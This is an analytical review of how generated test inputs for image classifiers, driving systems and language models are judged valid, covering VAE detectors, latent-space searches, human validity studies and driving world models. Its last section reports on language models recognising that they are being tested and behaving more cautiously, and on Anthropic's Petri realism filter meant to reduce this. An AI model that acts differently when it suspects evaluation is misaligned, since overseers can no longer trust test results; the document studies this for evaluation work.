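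The choice of datasets also limits the results. Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN to avoid the misleadingly high densities described in the fourth section for models trained on CIFAR-10. That was reasonable for a first experiment, but it left the method untested against a known failure of its main component. On CIFAR-10, an added density term might push the search towards smooth, simple images that aren't valid.

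### Can't one model do both jobs?

One could object that a separate detector is unnecessary, because many generative models can both generate inputs and score them. In principle, a VAE could do both, which would avoid training a second model.

If a generative model's own density is used to filter the images it produces, its errors can go unchecked. Suppose it produces 1,000 digits, 200 of them invalid because it has blurred the boundary between fours and nines. It probably gives those 200 a high density, since it produces them so often, in which case filtering by density won't remove them. A separate detector that rejects 90% of invalid images and 5% of valid ones would leave 780 images, 20 of them invalid.

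That benefit depends on the two models making different mistakes. If the detector has the same architecture and training data as the generator, it may accept the same blurred digits. A second model can't restore valid inputs that the first one leaves out.

Using different kinds of evidence should help more than using two similar models. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several measures of image validity with active learning, in which a program selects the most informative images for people to label. This combination significantly outperformed validators that used only a VAE's reconstruction error or only a measure of visual quality. Human labels are useful because a person doesn't make the same mistakes as a model trained on the same images.

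### What about attacks and accidents?

Another objection is that real inputs don't stay within the training distribution. Attackers can choose any input, and bad weather, dirty lenses and new styles of handwriting produce images that the training data may not contain. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) says that networks misbehave severely on out-of-distribution inputs that are highly likely to occur in use. It tests corrupted, adversarial, natural, temporal and label shifts.

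This is a strong objection to discarding every out-of-distribution input, but not to checking validity. A crossed seven or a digit seen through a slightly dirty lens is valid if the system is meant to read it, and a tester should keep it whatever score the detector gives it. Noise that an attacker adds to fool the network matters too, though Riccio and Tonella consider tests with such noise more relevant to security than to whether the network does its ordinary job.

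A classifier should reject static or a letter, but it can't do that without a "none of these" output. Dola and colleagues therefore suggest a "defensive" design that puts an out-of-distribution detector in front of the classifier. If the detector accepts the input, the network classifies it. Otherwise the system returns an error, as a square-root function does when given a negative number.

The network and the detector then need different tests. Dola and colleagues would test the network only on in-distribution inputs and the detector on a much wider range. The detector is faulty if it accepts static, because the network will then label it as a digit, or if it rejects a legible crossed seven that the system is supposed to read. A wrong rejection is less serious in a form reader, which can pass the image to a clerk, than in a car on a motorway, which may have no safe way to refuse an input.

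A generative model trained on digits is a poor source of tests for the detector because it is meant to produce images that resemble its training data. A tester can instead use letters and clothing from other datasets, or add increasing amounts of blur and noise to real digits. Letters are easy to judge because the tester knows where they came from. Heavily blurred digits are harder, since someone has to decide how blurred a digit must be before the system should stop answering.

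Dola and colleagues hope this design would make coverage meaningful again, because tests that cover more of the detector and the network would exercise more of what each is supposed to do. They only sketch the idea, and it seems doubtful that it would work if the detector is itself a neural network. Valid and invalid inputs would pass through the same neurons in the detector, as they do in a classifier, so high coverage still wouldn't show that the tests had checked the detector's decisions on both kinds of input.

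Their joint objective may be more useful for this design than for counting valid tests. Optimizing it finds images that a network misreads and the detector accepts. In a defensive system, every such image is a failure of the whole system, whether or not the image is valid. An invalid image that fools the VAE would wrongly count as a good test of the network, but in a defensive system it exposes a flaw in the detector. An attacker with access to both models could run the same search. A person still has to inspect the images, because the detector's score can't show whether the detector or the network needs repair.

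## What changes when the search for failures runs inside a generative model?

DeepXplore with the VAE's term still changes pixels, and it needs a threshold to reject the bad images it makes. A tester can instead search over the latent vectors of a generative model, so that every candidate is an image the model can produce. On the ring from the first section, the tester varies the angle and the random number u that the sampler turns into a point, rather than x and y. Every choice of angle and u gives a point on the ring.

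The search space also becomes much smaller. Some VAEs represent a 784-pixel MNIST image with fewer than ten latent numbers. But a trained decoder is less exact than the ring's sampler and can produce invalid images.

### Putting a decoder in front of the network

Toledo and colleagues use this idea to check properties of a network. A property states that whenever an input meets a precondition, the output meets a postcondition. A *falsifier* searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, and a *verifier* tries to prove that none exists. Without a model of the data, both tools consider every combination of pixel values, so a single image of static can count as a counterexample and rule out a proof.

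Their method, distribution-based falsification and verification (DFV), has five steps:

1. Train a generative model on the data and keep the part that turns latent vectors into images. For a VAE, this is the decoder g.
2. Attach g to the front of the network under test, N. The combined network takes a latent vector z and returns N(g(z)).
3. Restate the property over latent vectors. "For every image x, pre(x) implies post(N(x))" becomes "for every z in [−c, c]ᵈ, pre(g(z)) implies post(N(g(z)))". Here d is the number of latent dimensions, and c limits each latent number because the tools need a bounded region.
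4. Run an existing falsifier or verifier on the combined network.
5. If the tool finds a latent vector that breaks the property, decode it to get the image.

Existing tools can often handle the combined network because the decoder is itself a neural network. For example, the falsifier PGD (projected gradient descent) can compute the gradient through the network and the decoder together. It follows this gradient in short steps and returns to the permitted region whenever it leaves.

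### Counterexamples that look like clothing

Toledo and colleagues first tested DFV on a small FashionMNIST classifier with 20 properties. One property requires the classifier to rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it labels an image as a sneaker. They ran four falsifiers and three verifiers five times on each property, with and without a decoder, and set c to 3. The decoder had only two latent dimensions and one hidden layer of 24 neurons, because the verifiers couldn't process a much more complex one.

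A separate, larger VAE with 100 latent dimensions was used to measure realism. It redraws an image 100 times, and the score is the average structural similarity between the image and its redrawings. Without the decoder, the falsifiers' counterexamples looked like random noise and had a median score under 0.1. Adding the decoder raised the median to over 0.6, and most counterexamples then bore some resemblance to boots, trousers or other clothes. The tools generally found fewer counterexamples with the decoder. In 100 runs, PGD found 71, down from 85 without it.

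The counterexamples from the decoder tended to score higher than real test images, which suggests that the score depends on something besides realism. A small decoder produces smooth, simple shapes, which are probably easier for a VAE to reconstruct than the details of a real garment. The reference VAE also learned from the same dataset as the decoder. The scores are therefore good evidence that the counterexamples are no longer noise, but weaker evidence that they are valid pictures of clothes. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that both the score and their visual judgement could mislead, and they planned studies with users.

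They also ran PGD with 90 other VAEs. Decoders with four hidden layers gave a median similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for those with one, but led to fewer counterexamples. More latent dimensions allowed more varied images, including odd ones such as a shirt that seemed to have a sandal printed on it. A tester would have trouble deciding how to label that image.

### A drone controller

The second experiment used DroNet, a network that predicts a drone's steering angle and probability of collision from a camera image. The ten properties tested limit how sharply the drone may turn when the predicted probability of collision is in a given range. DroNet was too large for the verifiers, so Toledo and colleagues used only PGD, which they ran five times for each property. They compared an ordinary search over pixels with searches through a VAE and a GAN, each with 512 latent dimensions.

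| Search space | Counterexamples in 50 runs | Properties broken | Median time to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 50 | 10 of 10 | 321 seconds |
| VAE latent space | 28 | 6 of 10 | 146 seconds |
| GAN latent space | 9 | 2 of 10 | 259 seconds |

The differences in time were not statistically significant, but the differences in similarity were much clearer. Counterexamples from the pixel search scored at most 0.11, while those from the latent searches scored at least 0.42. The VAE produced blurry scenes with features such as roads, trees and horizons. The GAN's images were sharper but had fewer recognisable road features.

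The reason the latent searches broke fewer properties is unclear. Toledo and colleagues argue that when a tool can break a property only without a generative model, its counterexamples are probably invalid. But the generative model may leave out scenes on which the network fails, or PGD may search less well through a longer network. The VAE search broke at least four properties that the GAN search didn't, so a search that finds no counterexample is weak evidence that a property holds on real images.

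### What does a proof in latent space cover?

A verifier can give stronger evidence than an unsuccessful search. On the clothing classifier, the verifier nnenum completed 25 proofs with the decoder attached, while no verifier proved any property of the original network. Each of the 20 properties was run five times, so the 25 proofs may cover as few as five properties. Still, they show that a property can fail on arbitrary pixels and hold on every image a decoder generates within the chosen region.

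That region may contain less of the latent distribution than its size suggests. Each coordinate of a standard Gaussian falls between −3 and 3 with probability 0.9973, so a cube with c = 3 contains 0.9973ᵈ of a d-dimensional latent distribution.

| Latent dimensions | Cube, c = 3 | Cube, c = 5 | Ball, radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.99994% | 99.99994% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 99.9999% | 99.9996% |
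| 100 | 76% | 99.994% | about 10⁻¹³% |
| 512 | 25% | 99.97% | practically 0% |

Toledo and colleagues write that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, and describe the covered region as a ball. That figure is correct only in one dimension. In 100 dimensions, samples lie about 10 units from the origin, so a ball of radius 5 contains almost none of them. The error doesn't affect their experiments because the tools search cubes, and a cube with c = 5 still contains 99.994% of a 100-dimensional distribution.

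In 100 dimensions with c = 3, most of the cube's volume consists of latent vectors that the Gaussian almost never produces. A typical point in the cube is about 17 from the origin, well beyond the samples. A verifier has to prove the property for these unlikely vectors too, and a falsifier may return one of them as a counterexample. The cube also leaves out about a quarter of the distribution.

Even a proof for every latent vector would cover only images that the decoder can produce exactly. With two latent dimensions, these images form a surface in a 784-dimensional space, and a real photograph will almost never lie on it. The proof wouldn't cover a photograph that differs from a decoded image by one pixel, or a style that the decoder can't produce.

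Decoded images can differ enough from real ones to change a network's answers. In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) classified small ImageNet photographs before and after encoding and decoding them. A ten-class classifier was right on 67.4% of the originals, 59.5% of the versions from an advanced VAE and 32.6% of those from a simple one. Toledo and colleagues agree that a proof is useful only with further evidence that the generative model represents the data faithfully.

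### Searching for the nearest change of answer

An earlier method, from *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020), searches outward from a real image. The paper first compared a search over pixels with one over a VAE's latent space, both aiming for the same surprise adequacy, the score DANDI estimates. Both searches reached similar scores, but the pixel search produced something like static and the latent search produced something like a digit.

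SINVAD's main search uses a genetic algorithm. It encodes a seed image x₀ with the VAE's encoder E, makes a population of latent vectors by adding noise, and decodes them. It then scores each decoded image x, where lower is better:

- f(x) = ∞ if the network gives x the same class as x₀
- f(x) = |E(x) − E(x₀)| otherwise

The algorithm keeps the vectors with the lowest scores, combines and alters them, and repeats. It therefore searches for the smallest move in latent space that changes the network's answer. It needs only the network's answers, so a tester can use it without access to the weights.

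The resulting images lie close to the boundary between two classes. On MNIST, the network's two highest class probabilities differed by 0.06 on average for SINVAD's images and by 0.996 for ordinary test digits. On small ImageNet photographs, the average differences were 0.04 and 0.20.

Many of these images are ambiguous. If an image is halfway between a 4 and a 9, a change in the network's answer isn't clearly a fault. Kang and colleagues therefore also suggest a use for the search that doesn't require a correct label for every image. For each pair of classes, they count how often a search that starts from one class reaches the other. A high count suggests the network confuses the two classes easily.

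They tested this by mixing the training labels of two classes that networks rarely confuse, such as 0 and 1. With at most 10% of the labels mixed, the search's success rate correlated with the amount of mixing at 0.877 on MNIST and 0.829 on ImageNet photographs. The error rate on ordinary test images correlated with it at 0.525 and 0.454, respectively. Once the mixing reached 20%, ordinary test images revealed the problem about as consistently as the search did. SINVAD could therefore help a developer find mild damage to a class boundary, even though many of the images it generates are poor individual tests.

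Other latent searches are designed to keep the class fixed. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues use a *conditional* VAE, which generates images of a requested class. That class serves as the expected label, although the decoder may still generate the wrong thing. Kang and colleagues point out that such models make it harder to generate images between classes.

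### Covering combinations of latent features

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) spreads its tests systematically across the whole latent space, which a search for the nearest failure doesn't try to do. It divides each latent dimension into 20 intervals of equal probability, then chooses tests so that every feasible combination of intervals in any three dimensions occurs at least once.

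Their VAE for MNIST has nine latent dimensions that carry information. With each divided into 20 intervals, testing every combination of all nine would take 20⁹ tests, or about 500 billion. Testing combinations of only three dimensions at a time leaves at most 672,000 to cover, because there are 84 ways to choose three dimensions and 8,000 combinations of intervals for each choice. Each test covers 84 of these combinations, and about 14,700 tests are enough to cover them all.

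CIT4DNN can also target rare inputs. It defines rarity by a latent vector's distance from the origin, which follows a chi distribution if the latent numbers are standard Gaussian. In two dimensions, for example, the tester can ask for vectors outside the central 97% of distances but inside the central 99%. These vectors lie in a ring between radii 2.90 and 3.26 or a tiny one between 0.10 and 0.17. If a sample for some combination of intervals falls outside the chosen range of distances, a constraint solver finds a point that is in that range and still within the same intervals. The tester therefore doesn't have to draw and discard many ordinary samples.

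Dola and colleagues counted faults by comparing the answers of two networks trained on the same data. The table shows the tests on which the networks disagreed.

| Distances from the origin | MNIST: disagreements | FashionMNIST: disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Central 99% | 768 of 14,658 (5.2%) | 4,341 of 17,777 (24.4%) |
| From 99% to 99.99% | 1,792 of 15,825 (11.3%) | 4,659 of 18,227 (25.6%) |
| From 99.99% to 99.9999% | 3,145 of 16,073 (19.6%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27.0%) |

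The share of disagreements almost quadruples from the most ordinary tests to the rarest on MNIST, but barely rises on FashionMNIST. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) criticises CIT4DNN for targeting rare inputs instead of a model's weaknesses, and the FashionMNIST results give this criticism some support.

The disagreements in the first row are also suspiciously common. On real MNIST test images, the two networks have error rates of 0.95% and 1.47%. They can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2.4% of those images. The same calculation gives a limit of 14.2% for FashionMNIST. Even on the ordinary generated tests, the disagreement rates are far above these limits. Some of the images the networks disagree on may be valid but difficult, while others may have no correct label, in which case a disagreement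 isn't a fault.

This also makes the rise on MNIST harder to interpret. Dola and colleagues found that CIT4DNN's tests were as realistic as random samples from the same VAE, but they compared realism only for the central 99% of distances. Further out, the decoder had fewer similar latent vectors to learn from, so it may produce worse digits as well as rarer ones.

In the CIT4DNN paper's comparison with SINVAD, CIT4DNN found 6.5 times as many faults and ran 90 times faster. For rare inputs, it found 111 times as many faults, but SINVAD cannot target particular distances, so the rare-input comparison is less informative.

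CIT4DNN guarantees 100% coverage of its chosen latent combinations, but not of the real data. For each VAE, Dola and colleagues measured the share of real test images that had at least one generated image nearby, judged by a separate network's features. The VAE they used reached 75% on MNIST but 27% on a set of simulated driving images. A test suite can cover every required latent combination and still contain nothing close to most real driving images.

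### Generating images from a written requirement

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) takes the expected behaviour from a written requirement instead of a second network or the label of a seed image. One requirement for a driving network is that it must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The generative model produces images of scenes with such a vehicle, and the tester checks that the network does not accelerate.

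Mozumder and colleagues first label the training images with terms such as "within 10 metres" and select those that meet the precondition. They then use these images to fine-tune Flux, a large text-to-image diffusion model. The fine-tuned model generates new images from the text of the precondition, and a program checks whether the network's output meets the postcondition. Fine-tuning was necessary because the original Flux model, given only the text, produced roads with cars travelling the wrong way and images with inconsistent camera heights.

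The tests covered 19 requirements across handwritten digits, faces and simulated driving. According to separate classifiers, 91.9% of the generated images met their preconditions, although the average for driving was 82.3%. The tests exposed failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. In a further study with four requirements for ImageNet classifiers, 93.7% to 99.5% of the tests passed.

A failure doesn't count if the image breaks the precondition. In the ten cases where fewer than 90% of tests passed, several of the researchers each inspected 30 failures. They found all the images realistic and reported false-positive rates below 11.5%. But these rates are shares of all tests, including those that passed, so they understate the share of failures that were false.

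The clearest example is a requirement to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11% of the tests failed. None of the 30 failures inspected was real, because each had a vehicle within that distance, yet the reported false-positive rate was 11.3%. The researchers then removed images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the fine-tuning data. After that, only one test in 1,000 failed, and it also broke the requirement's precondition.

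A failure that meets the precondition can still be due to a fault in the requirement rather than the network. For example, the network often broke another requirement, to slow down for a red or yellow light, when the light was far away. Mozumder and colleagues suggest limiting this requirement to lights within 25 metres.

### Where a separate detector is still needed

A decoder is a continuous function, so moving gradually from the latent vector of a sneaker to that of a coat changes the image gradually. Some images along the way may show neither item. Networks' predictions on such images are often uncertain, so a search for failures is likely to find them.

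Even a few invalid images can then cause most of the failures. If 2% of the decoder's images are invalid and the failure rates match the previous section's example (1% for valid images and 50% for invalid ones), more than half of the failures are false. A search that looks for failures could increase that proportion.

An out-of-distribution detector that doesn't share the decoder's mistakes can help remove shapes partway between two garments. CIT4DNN sends its decoded images straight to the networks, without the separate detector that Dola uses when measuring coverage. But a strict detector might reject the rare but valid images that CIT4DNN is meant to find.

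A general detector would not have caught the false failures at the green light. A car close ahead is normal on a road, so those images could be in-distribution. The tester needs a classifier that recognises whether the particular precondition holds. Mozumder and colleagues had trained such classifiers, but used them to measure how often the images matched the preconditions, not to discard mismatches before counting failures.

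For verification, a tester could in principle include the detector in the precondition, so that the property applies only to decoded images the detector accepts. The verifier would then have to analyse the decoder, the detector and the network under test together. Toledo and colleagues already had to limit the decoder to a single hidden layer because of the verifiers in their experiments.

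## Do people and independent checkers accept the generated tests as valid?

Generated tests have mostly been judged either by the researchers who built the generator or by models trained on the same data. Several groups have asked independent people to judge tests for image classifiers and driving systems. When the tests are for language models, another language model usually judges them.

Riccio and Tonella define an input as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels the system is meant to use. They distinguish validity from realism. A digitally altered photograph of a dog can look very unrealistic and still clearly show a dog.

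### What people see in generated images

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators. Three of them, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and SINVAD, appeared in earlier sections. The other two are Feature Perturbations, which changes the activations in the early layers of a generative model, and DeepJanus, which turns a digit into a line drawing and moves its control points. Each generator made 100 images that a classifier mislabeled for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which made none for ImageNet because it cannot draw photographs. The intended label was always 5 for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet.

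The 220 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Two judges saw each image and either chose its class or said it didn't belong to the domain. Riccio and Tonella left out images if the two judges disagreed about validity. In the table, the first figure is the share of the remaining images that people found valid. The second is the share of those valid images that still showed the intended class.

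| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| SINVAD | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

People accepted most of the images as valid, but many no longer showed the digit they were labelled with. The judges agreed about 74 of SINVAD's 100 house numbers and accepted 67 of them, but only about six of those 67 still showed a 5. The classifier may have been right to give a different answer on the other 61 or so. DLFuzz makes only slight changes, so its 50% on SVHN may partly reflect how hard it is to read small, blurry house numbers that often have other digits beside them.

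Leaving out disagreements also makes the results look better. On SVHN, both judges accepted only 296 of the 500 tests (59%), while the table's figures average 81%.

SINVAD and Feature Perturbations used the same GAN, BigGAN, for ImageNet, but people found all of Feature Perturbations' images valid and only 60% of SINVAD's. Riccio and Tonella think this is because Feature Perturbations keeps the GAN's activations within the range seen in training. The numbers are very small, though. The judges agreed on only ten of SINVAD's images and found six of those valid.

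### How well do automatic validators match people?

Riccio and Tonella compared these verdicts with those of two validators that use VAEs. One was Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV), the detector Dola and colleagues used. The other, SelfOracle, needs no examples of invalid data. It fits a curve to the VAE's reconstruction errors on the training images and sets the threshold so that only one training image in 10,000 should fail.

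The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people had accepted most of the images, so a program that accepted every image would have agreed with them 88% of the time.

| Dataset | DAIV agrees | SelfOracle agrees | Accepting everything | Invalid images | Rejected by DAIV | Rejected by SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 67% | 83% | 96% | 19 | 0 | 0 |
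| SVHN | 70% | 76% | 81% | 70 | 40 | 29 |
| ImageNet | 87% | 87% | 87% | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the images that the validators correctly rejected were DeepJanus's house numbers. DeepJanus draws them in black and white, unlike anything in SVHN, and the validators rejected nearly all of them, including 46 that people could read. Among all the other tests, people judged 65 images invalid. DAIV rejected ten of these and SelfOracle rejected none.

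DAIV's verdicts on DeepXplore's MNIST tests were almost the reverse of the human ones. It rejected 65 of the 75 digits that people could read and accepted all 18 images that they couldn't. DeepXplore's lighting change had turned some digits almost completely white or black, and a VAE can probably reconstruct a nearly blank image more easily than a legible digit with faint noise behind it. On ImageNet, the VAEs had learned to reconstruct such a wide range of textures and edges that they also accepted pictures in which people saw only an incoherent patchwork.

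A different kind of detector might do better. Zhang, Keung and colleagues compared DAIV with three other detectors in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, using tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and SINVAD. PixelCNN++ estimates density, while DeepKNN (the nearest-neighbour method) and DeepSVDD (a one-class method that fits a ball around the training data) measure distance. Four volunteers judged the tests, with a third vote whenever two disagreed. For MNIST, they said which digit they saw, if any. For photographs from a car's windscreen, they said whether the image was likely to occur in real driving, which is closer to a question about realism.

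| Validator | Agreement with people, MNIST | Agreement with people, driving |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 49% | 62% |
| DAIV | 51% | 60% |
| DeepKNN | 72% | 72% |
| DeepSVDD | 69% | 77% |
| Accepting everything | 84% | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend distance methods for complex images, and both distance methods agreed with people clearly more often than PixelCNN++ and DAIV did. Only DeepSVDD on driving images did better than accepting every image, and only by two points. The last row of the table is calculated from Zhang and colleagues' counts of valid images.

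People rejected all 100 of SINVAD's driving images because they were so blurred. DAIV and DeepSVDD accepted all 100, and DeepKNN accepted 99. PixelCNN++ rejected 75 of them, but it also rejected all 100 of DLFuzz's driving images, all of which people found valid.

The human verdicts vary between studies too. People accepted all of SINVAD's digits in Riccio and Tonella's study but only 52% in Zhang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different classifiers, starting images and ways of handling disagreements between judges. A tester therefore can't assume that a generator's validity rate in one experiment will hold in another.

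Zhang and colleagues also added the score of the best validator to the search, as Dola and colleagues had done with their VAE. This time people, not the model that guided the search, judged whether the tests were valid. The share of valid tests rose by between 2 and 10 percentage points in four of the eight combinations of generator and dataset, and stayed the same in the other four, three of which were already at 100%. With about 100 images per combination, even the largest rise, from 75% to 85%, could be partly due to chance. In one MNIST combination, people rejected 17% of the images that DAIV classified as valid after guiding the search. So guiding the search probably helps, but by much less than it seemed to when validity was measured with the VAE itself.

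### Do newer generative models make better tests?

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs, GANs and a diffusion model using the same latent-space search. It used 364 human judges and no automatic validators, because Riccio and Tonella had shown that such validators don't detect when an input has lost its label.

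Each search starts from a latent vector whose image the classifier gets right. A genetic algorithm then changes the vector to reduce

f(x) = p_expected(x) − max_{i ≠ expected} p_i(x)

where p_i(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class i. If the classifier gives a 7 a probability of 0.6 and its next choice, 1, a probability of 0.3, then f is 0.3. The search stops when f falls below zero, because the classifier then prefers another class.

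The table shows the results for the larger of two step sizes, with 100 starting images for each model and task. The three numbers are the counts of failures found, failures that both judges called valid, and valid failures that kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| SVHN | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
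| ImageNet, teddy bears | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

The searches found 1,104 failures, and about a third of them (363) were valid images with the right label. A tester who counted every failure without checking it would have overstated the number of useful ones by a factor of three.

The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, did best on photographs and worst on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it did poorly on MNIST because its original training data were in colour. They report that it produced up to 32 times as many label-preserving tests as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, a factor of about seven. On ImageNet, the VAE found few failures, mainly because the classifier already misclassified most of the VAE's starting images, including 86 of the 100 teddy bears.

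Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps make the images less valid overall. For Stable Diffusion on SVHN, however, the larger step found more failures in total but only four valid ones with the right label, compared with 15 for the smaller step.

Stable Diffusion is also slow, taking one to two seconds per image, while the VAEs and GANs took at most 0.02 seconds. The average CIFAR-10 search with the larger step needed about 14 rounds of 25 images, or about 11 minutes per starting image, compared with about one second for the VAE.

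### Altering the scenery in a driving simulator

A driving system outputs actions, so an altered road scene keeps its label only if the correct steering stays the same. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) changed what the car's camera sees but not the simulator's roads or physics. For example, a diffusion model can turn a sunny road into a road in a dust storm. The driving system steers based on the altered image, while the simulator moves the car on the original road.

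They tried three methods:

- *Instruction editing* changes the whole picture to follow a command such as "change season to autumn".
- *Inpainting* keeps the pixels of the road and repaints everything else.
- *Inpainting with refinement* then lightly reworks the whole picture, so that the road and its new surroundings match.

Instruction editing and refinement can bend the road or add a junction. The program therefore checks each altered picture automatically, using another network to mark the road in the original and altered pictures and then comparing the two outlines. If their similarity is below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program discards the altered picture and makes a new one.

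To test this check, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of pictures, half of which it had accepted, and asked whether both pictures showed the same road. At least two thirds of the participants gave the same answer for 87 pairs.

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3%, but they divide the three wrong acceptances by all 87 pairs. The check accepted 13% of the pairs that people found invalid (3 of 23) and rejected 25% of the valid ones (16 of 64). It still caught invalid pictures far better than the VAE validators did on digits and photographs. Its task is easier, since it has the original picture and only needs to compare one feature.

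In a second survey, people rated how realistic individual pictures looked. They rated pictures made by inpainting with refinement the most realistic of the three methods and those made by instruction editing the least.

Baresi and colleagues then tested four lane-keeping systems in 108 simulations. The cars left the road or hit something 600 times, compared with 31 times under the simulator's own weather and lighting. The two sets of simulations may not have covered the same amount of driving, so this ratio is less informative than which method caused the failures. Instruction editing caused 411 of the 600. It was the least realistic method, and the check discarded about 48% of its pictures, compared with 12% for inpainting with refinement and under 1% for plain inpainting. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic pictures may mislead a driving system even when the road is correct.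 The surveys didn't separately rate the pictures that led to failures, so it's unclear how many of the 411 would happen on a real road. The 189 failures from the other two methods are more convincing.

The check also doesn't show whether the new scenery should change how the car drives. Snow makes a road slippery, so the right steering may differ even if the road has the same shape. Baresi and colleagues say they left out conditions like snow and rain for this reason, although "winter" was one of the nine settings they tested.

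Running a diffusion model during the simulation raised the time for one test from 15.7 minutes to between 53 and 77 minutes. For each setting, the researchers trained a faster network to imitate the diffusion model's pictures, which cut the time to 16.0 minutes. Training 36 of these networks took more than 150 hours of GPU time, but each needs training only once.

They also tried the method on InterFuser, a driving system that uses three cameras and a laser scanner, in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. For this test, the program also had to preserve pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles, but did neither in the unaltered scenes.

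### Driving worlds that a model generates completely

Baresi and colleagues kept the simulator because they doubted that a generative model could reproduce collisions accurately. Several groups have since built "world models" that generate the road, the other vehicles and their reactions as the car drives. Frames generated this way have no original picture to be compared with, and a frame can look perfect while the traffic behaves impossibly.

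Researchers don't agree on what these simulated worlds should match. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists several possible aims: reproducing the statistics of real traffic, producing plausible reactions to anything the tested car does, or reproducing recorded driving or the thinking behind it. A world could achieve one of these aims but not another. For instance, its vehicles might keep realistic distances on average but never brake when the tested car cuts in.

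*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) distinguishes measures that compare generated frames or predictions with recordings, such as FID, from measures of what happens when a system drives in the world. Good visual quality isn't enough for a test. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a benchmark in which it did not guarantee task success, and control over the generated world mattered more.

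Recent papers use several kinds of judge:

- *People.* For *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), 15 experts in autonomous driving compared videos of 60 scenarios from several models. They also gave scores out of five for visual quality, for whether vehicles kept the same appearance, for physical realism and for whether the scene suited its location.
- *Traffic statistics and an independent model.* *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares the accelerations, relative speeds and times to collision of 1,715 simulated vehicles with recorded traffic. For the vehicles' light signals, a vision-language model that had no part in the training reads the state of the lamps.
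- *A human driver's recorded route.* In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), the researchers replayed the route that a person had really driven, and it completed all 90 test events. If it had failed, the generated world would have been the likely cause. But this test doesn't show how the world responds to a car that takes a different route.
- *Tests with real vehicles.* *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of a driving system in the generated world and on real vehicles. The ranking was the same for dangerous lane changes and for late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. (The sign is presumably negative because a high number is good on one scale and bad on the other.)

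Comparison with real vehicles is the most relevant evidence because it tests whether the generated world leads to the right conclusions. But the comparison covers only six versions, so a standard calculation puts the first correlation anywhere between about 0.24 and 0.99. A correct ranking also doesn't show that any particular failure in the generated world would happen on a road.

### Can a language model tell when it is being tested?

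A test for a language model is often a conversation with an invented user, documents and tools. Nearly any text is a valid input for such a model, so the image researchers' definition of validity doesn't help much. A model may also recognise the test and behave more cautiously than it would with a real user. The test then mismeasures the model's normal behaviour, even if every sentence makes sense. Validity therefore has to include realism, which Riccio and Tonella could set aside.

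Petri is an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One language model, the auditor, simulates the user and the tools for the model under test, and a third model scores the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds a realism filter, a language model that checks each of the auditor's messages before the tested model receives it. If a message seems implausible, the filter sends it back to the auditor to be rewritten.

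The filter has to allow some features that may make a scenario look like a test. For example, a test of whether a model misuses secret information has to give the model secret information. Anthropic calls such clues "task-driven". The filter is supposed to remove only "environment-driven" clues, such as a user who behaves oddly or tools that contradict each other. Anthropic says that the boundary is often unclear and that the filter sometimes rejects too much or too little.

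Anthropic also rewrote the instructions for its test scenarios by hand, and tested both this change and the filter on ten models, using two auditors and three judges. The rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested fell by a median of 37.2% with the filter, 21.7% with the new instructions and 47.3% with both. These are relative falls, so a 47.3% fall would reduce a rate of 40% to about 21%.

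Anthropic made these improvements by repeatedly checking whether the models said in their reasoning that they were in a test. It expects the changes to affect models that notice a test without saying so too, but has no concrete evidence of how much. The more realistic, rewritten scenarios also hid opportunities for misbehaviour among ordinary material and introduced them later, and some models missed them. A lower rate of misbehaviour in these tests could therefore mean that fewer models reached the situation the test was about.

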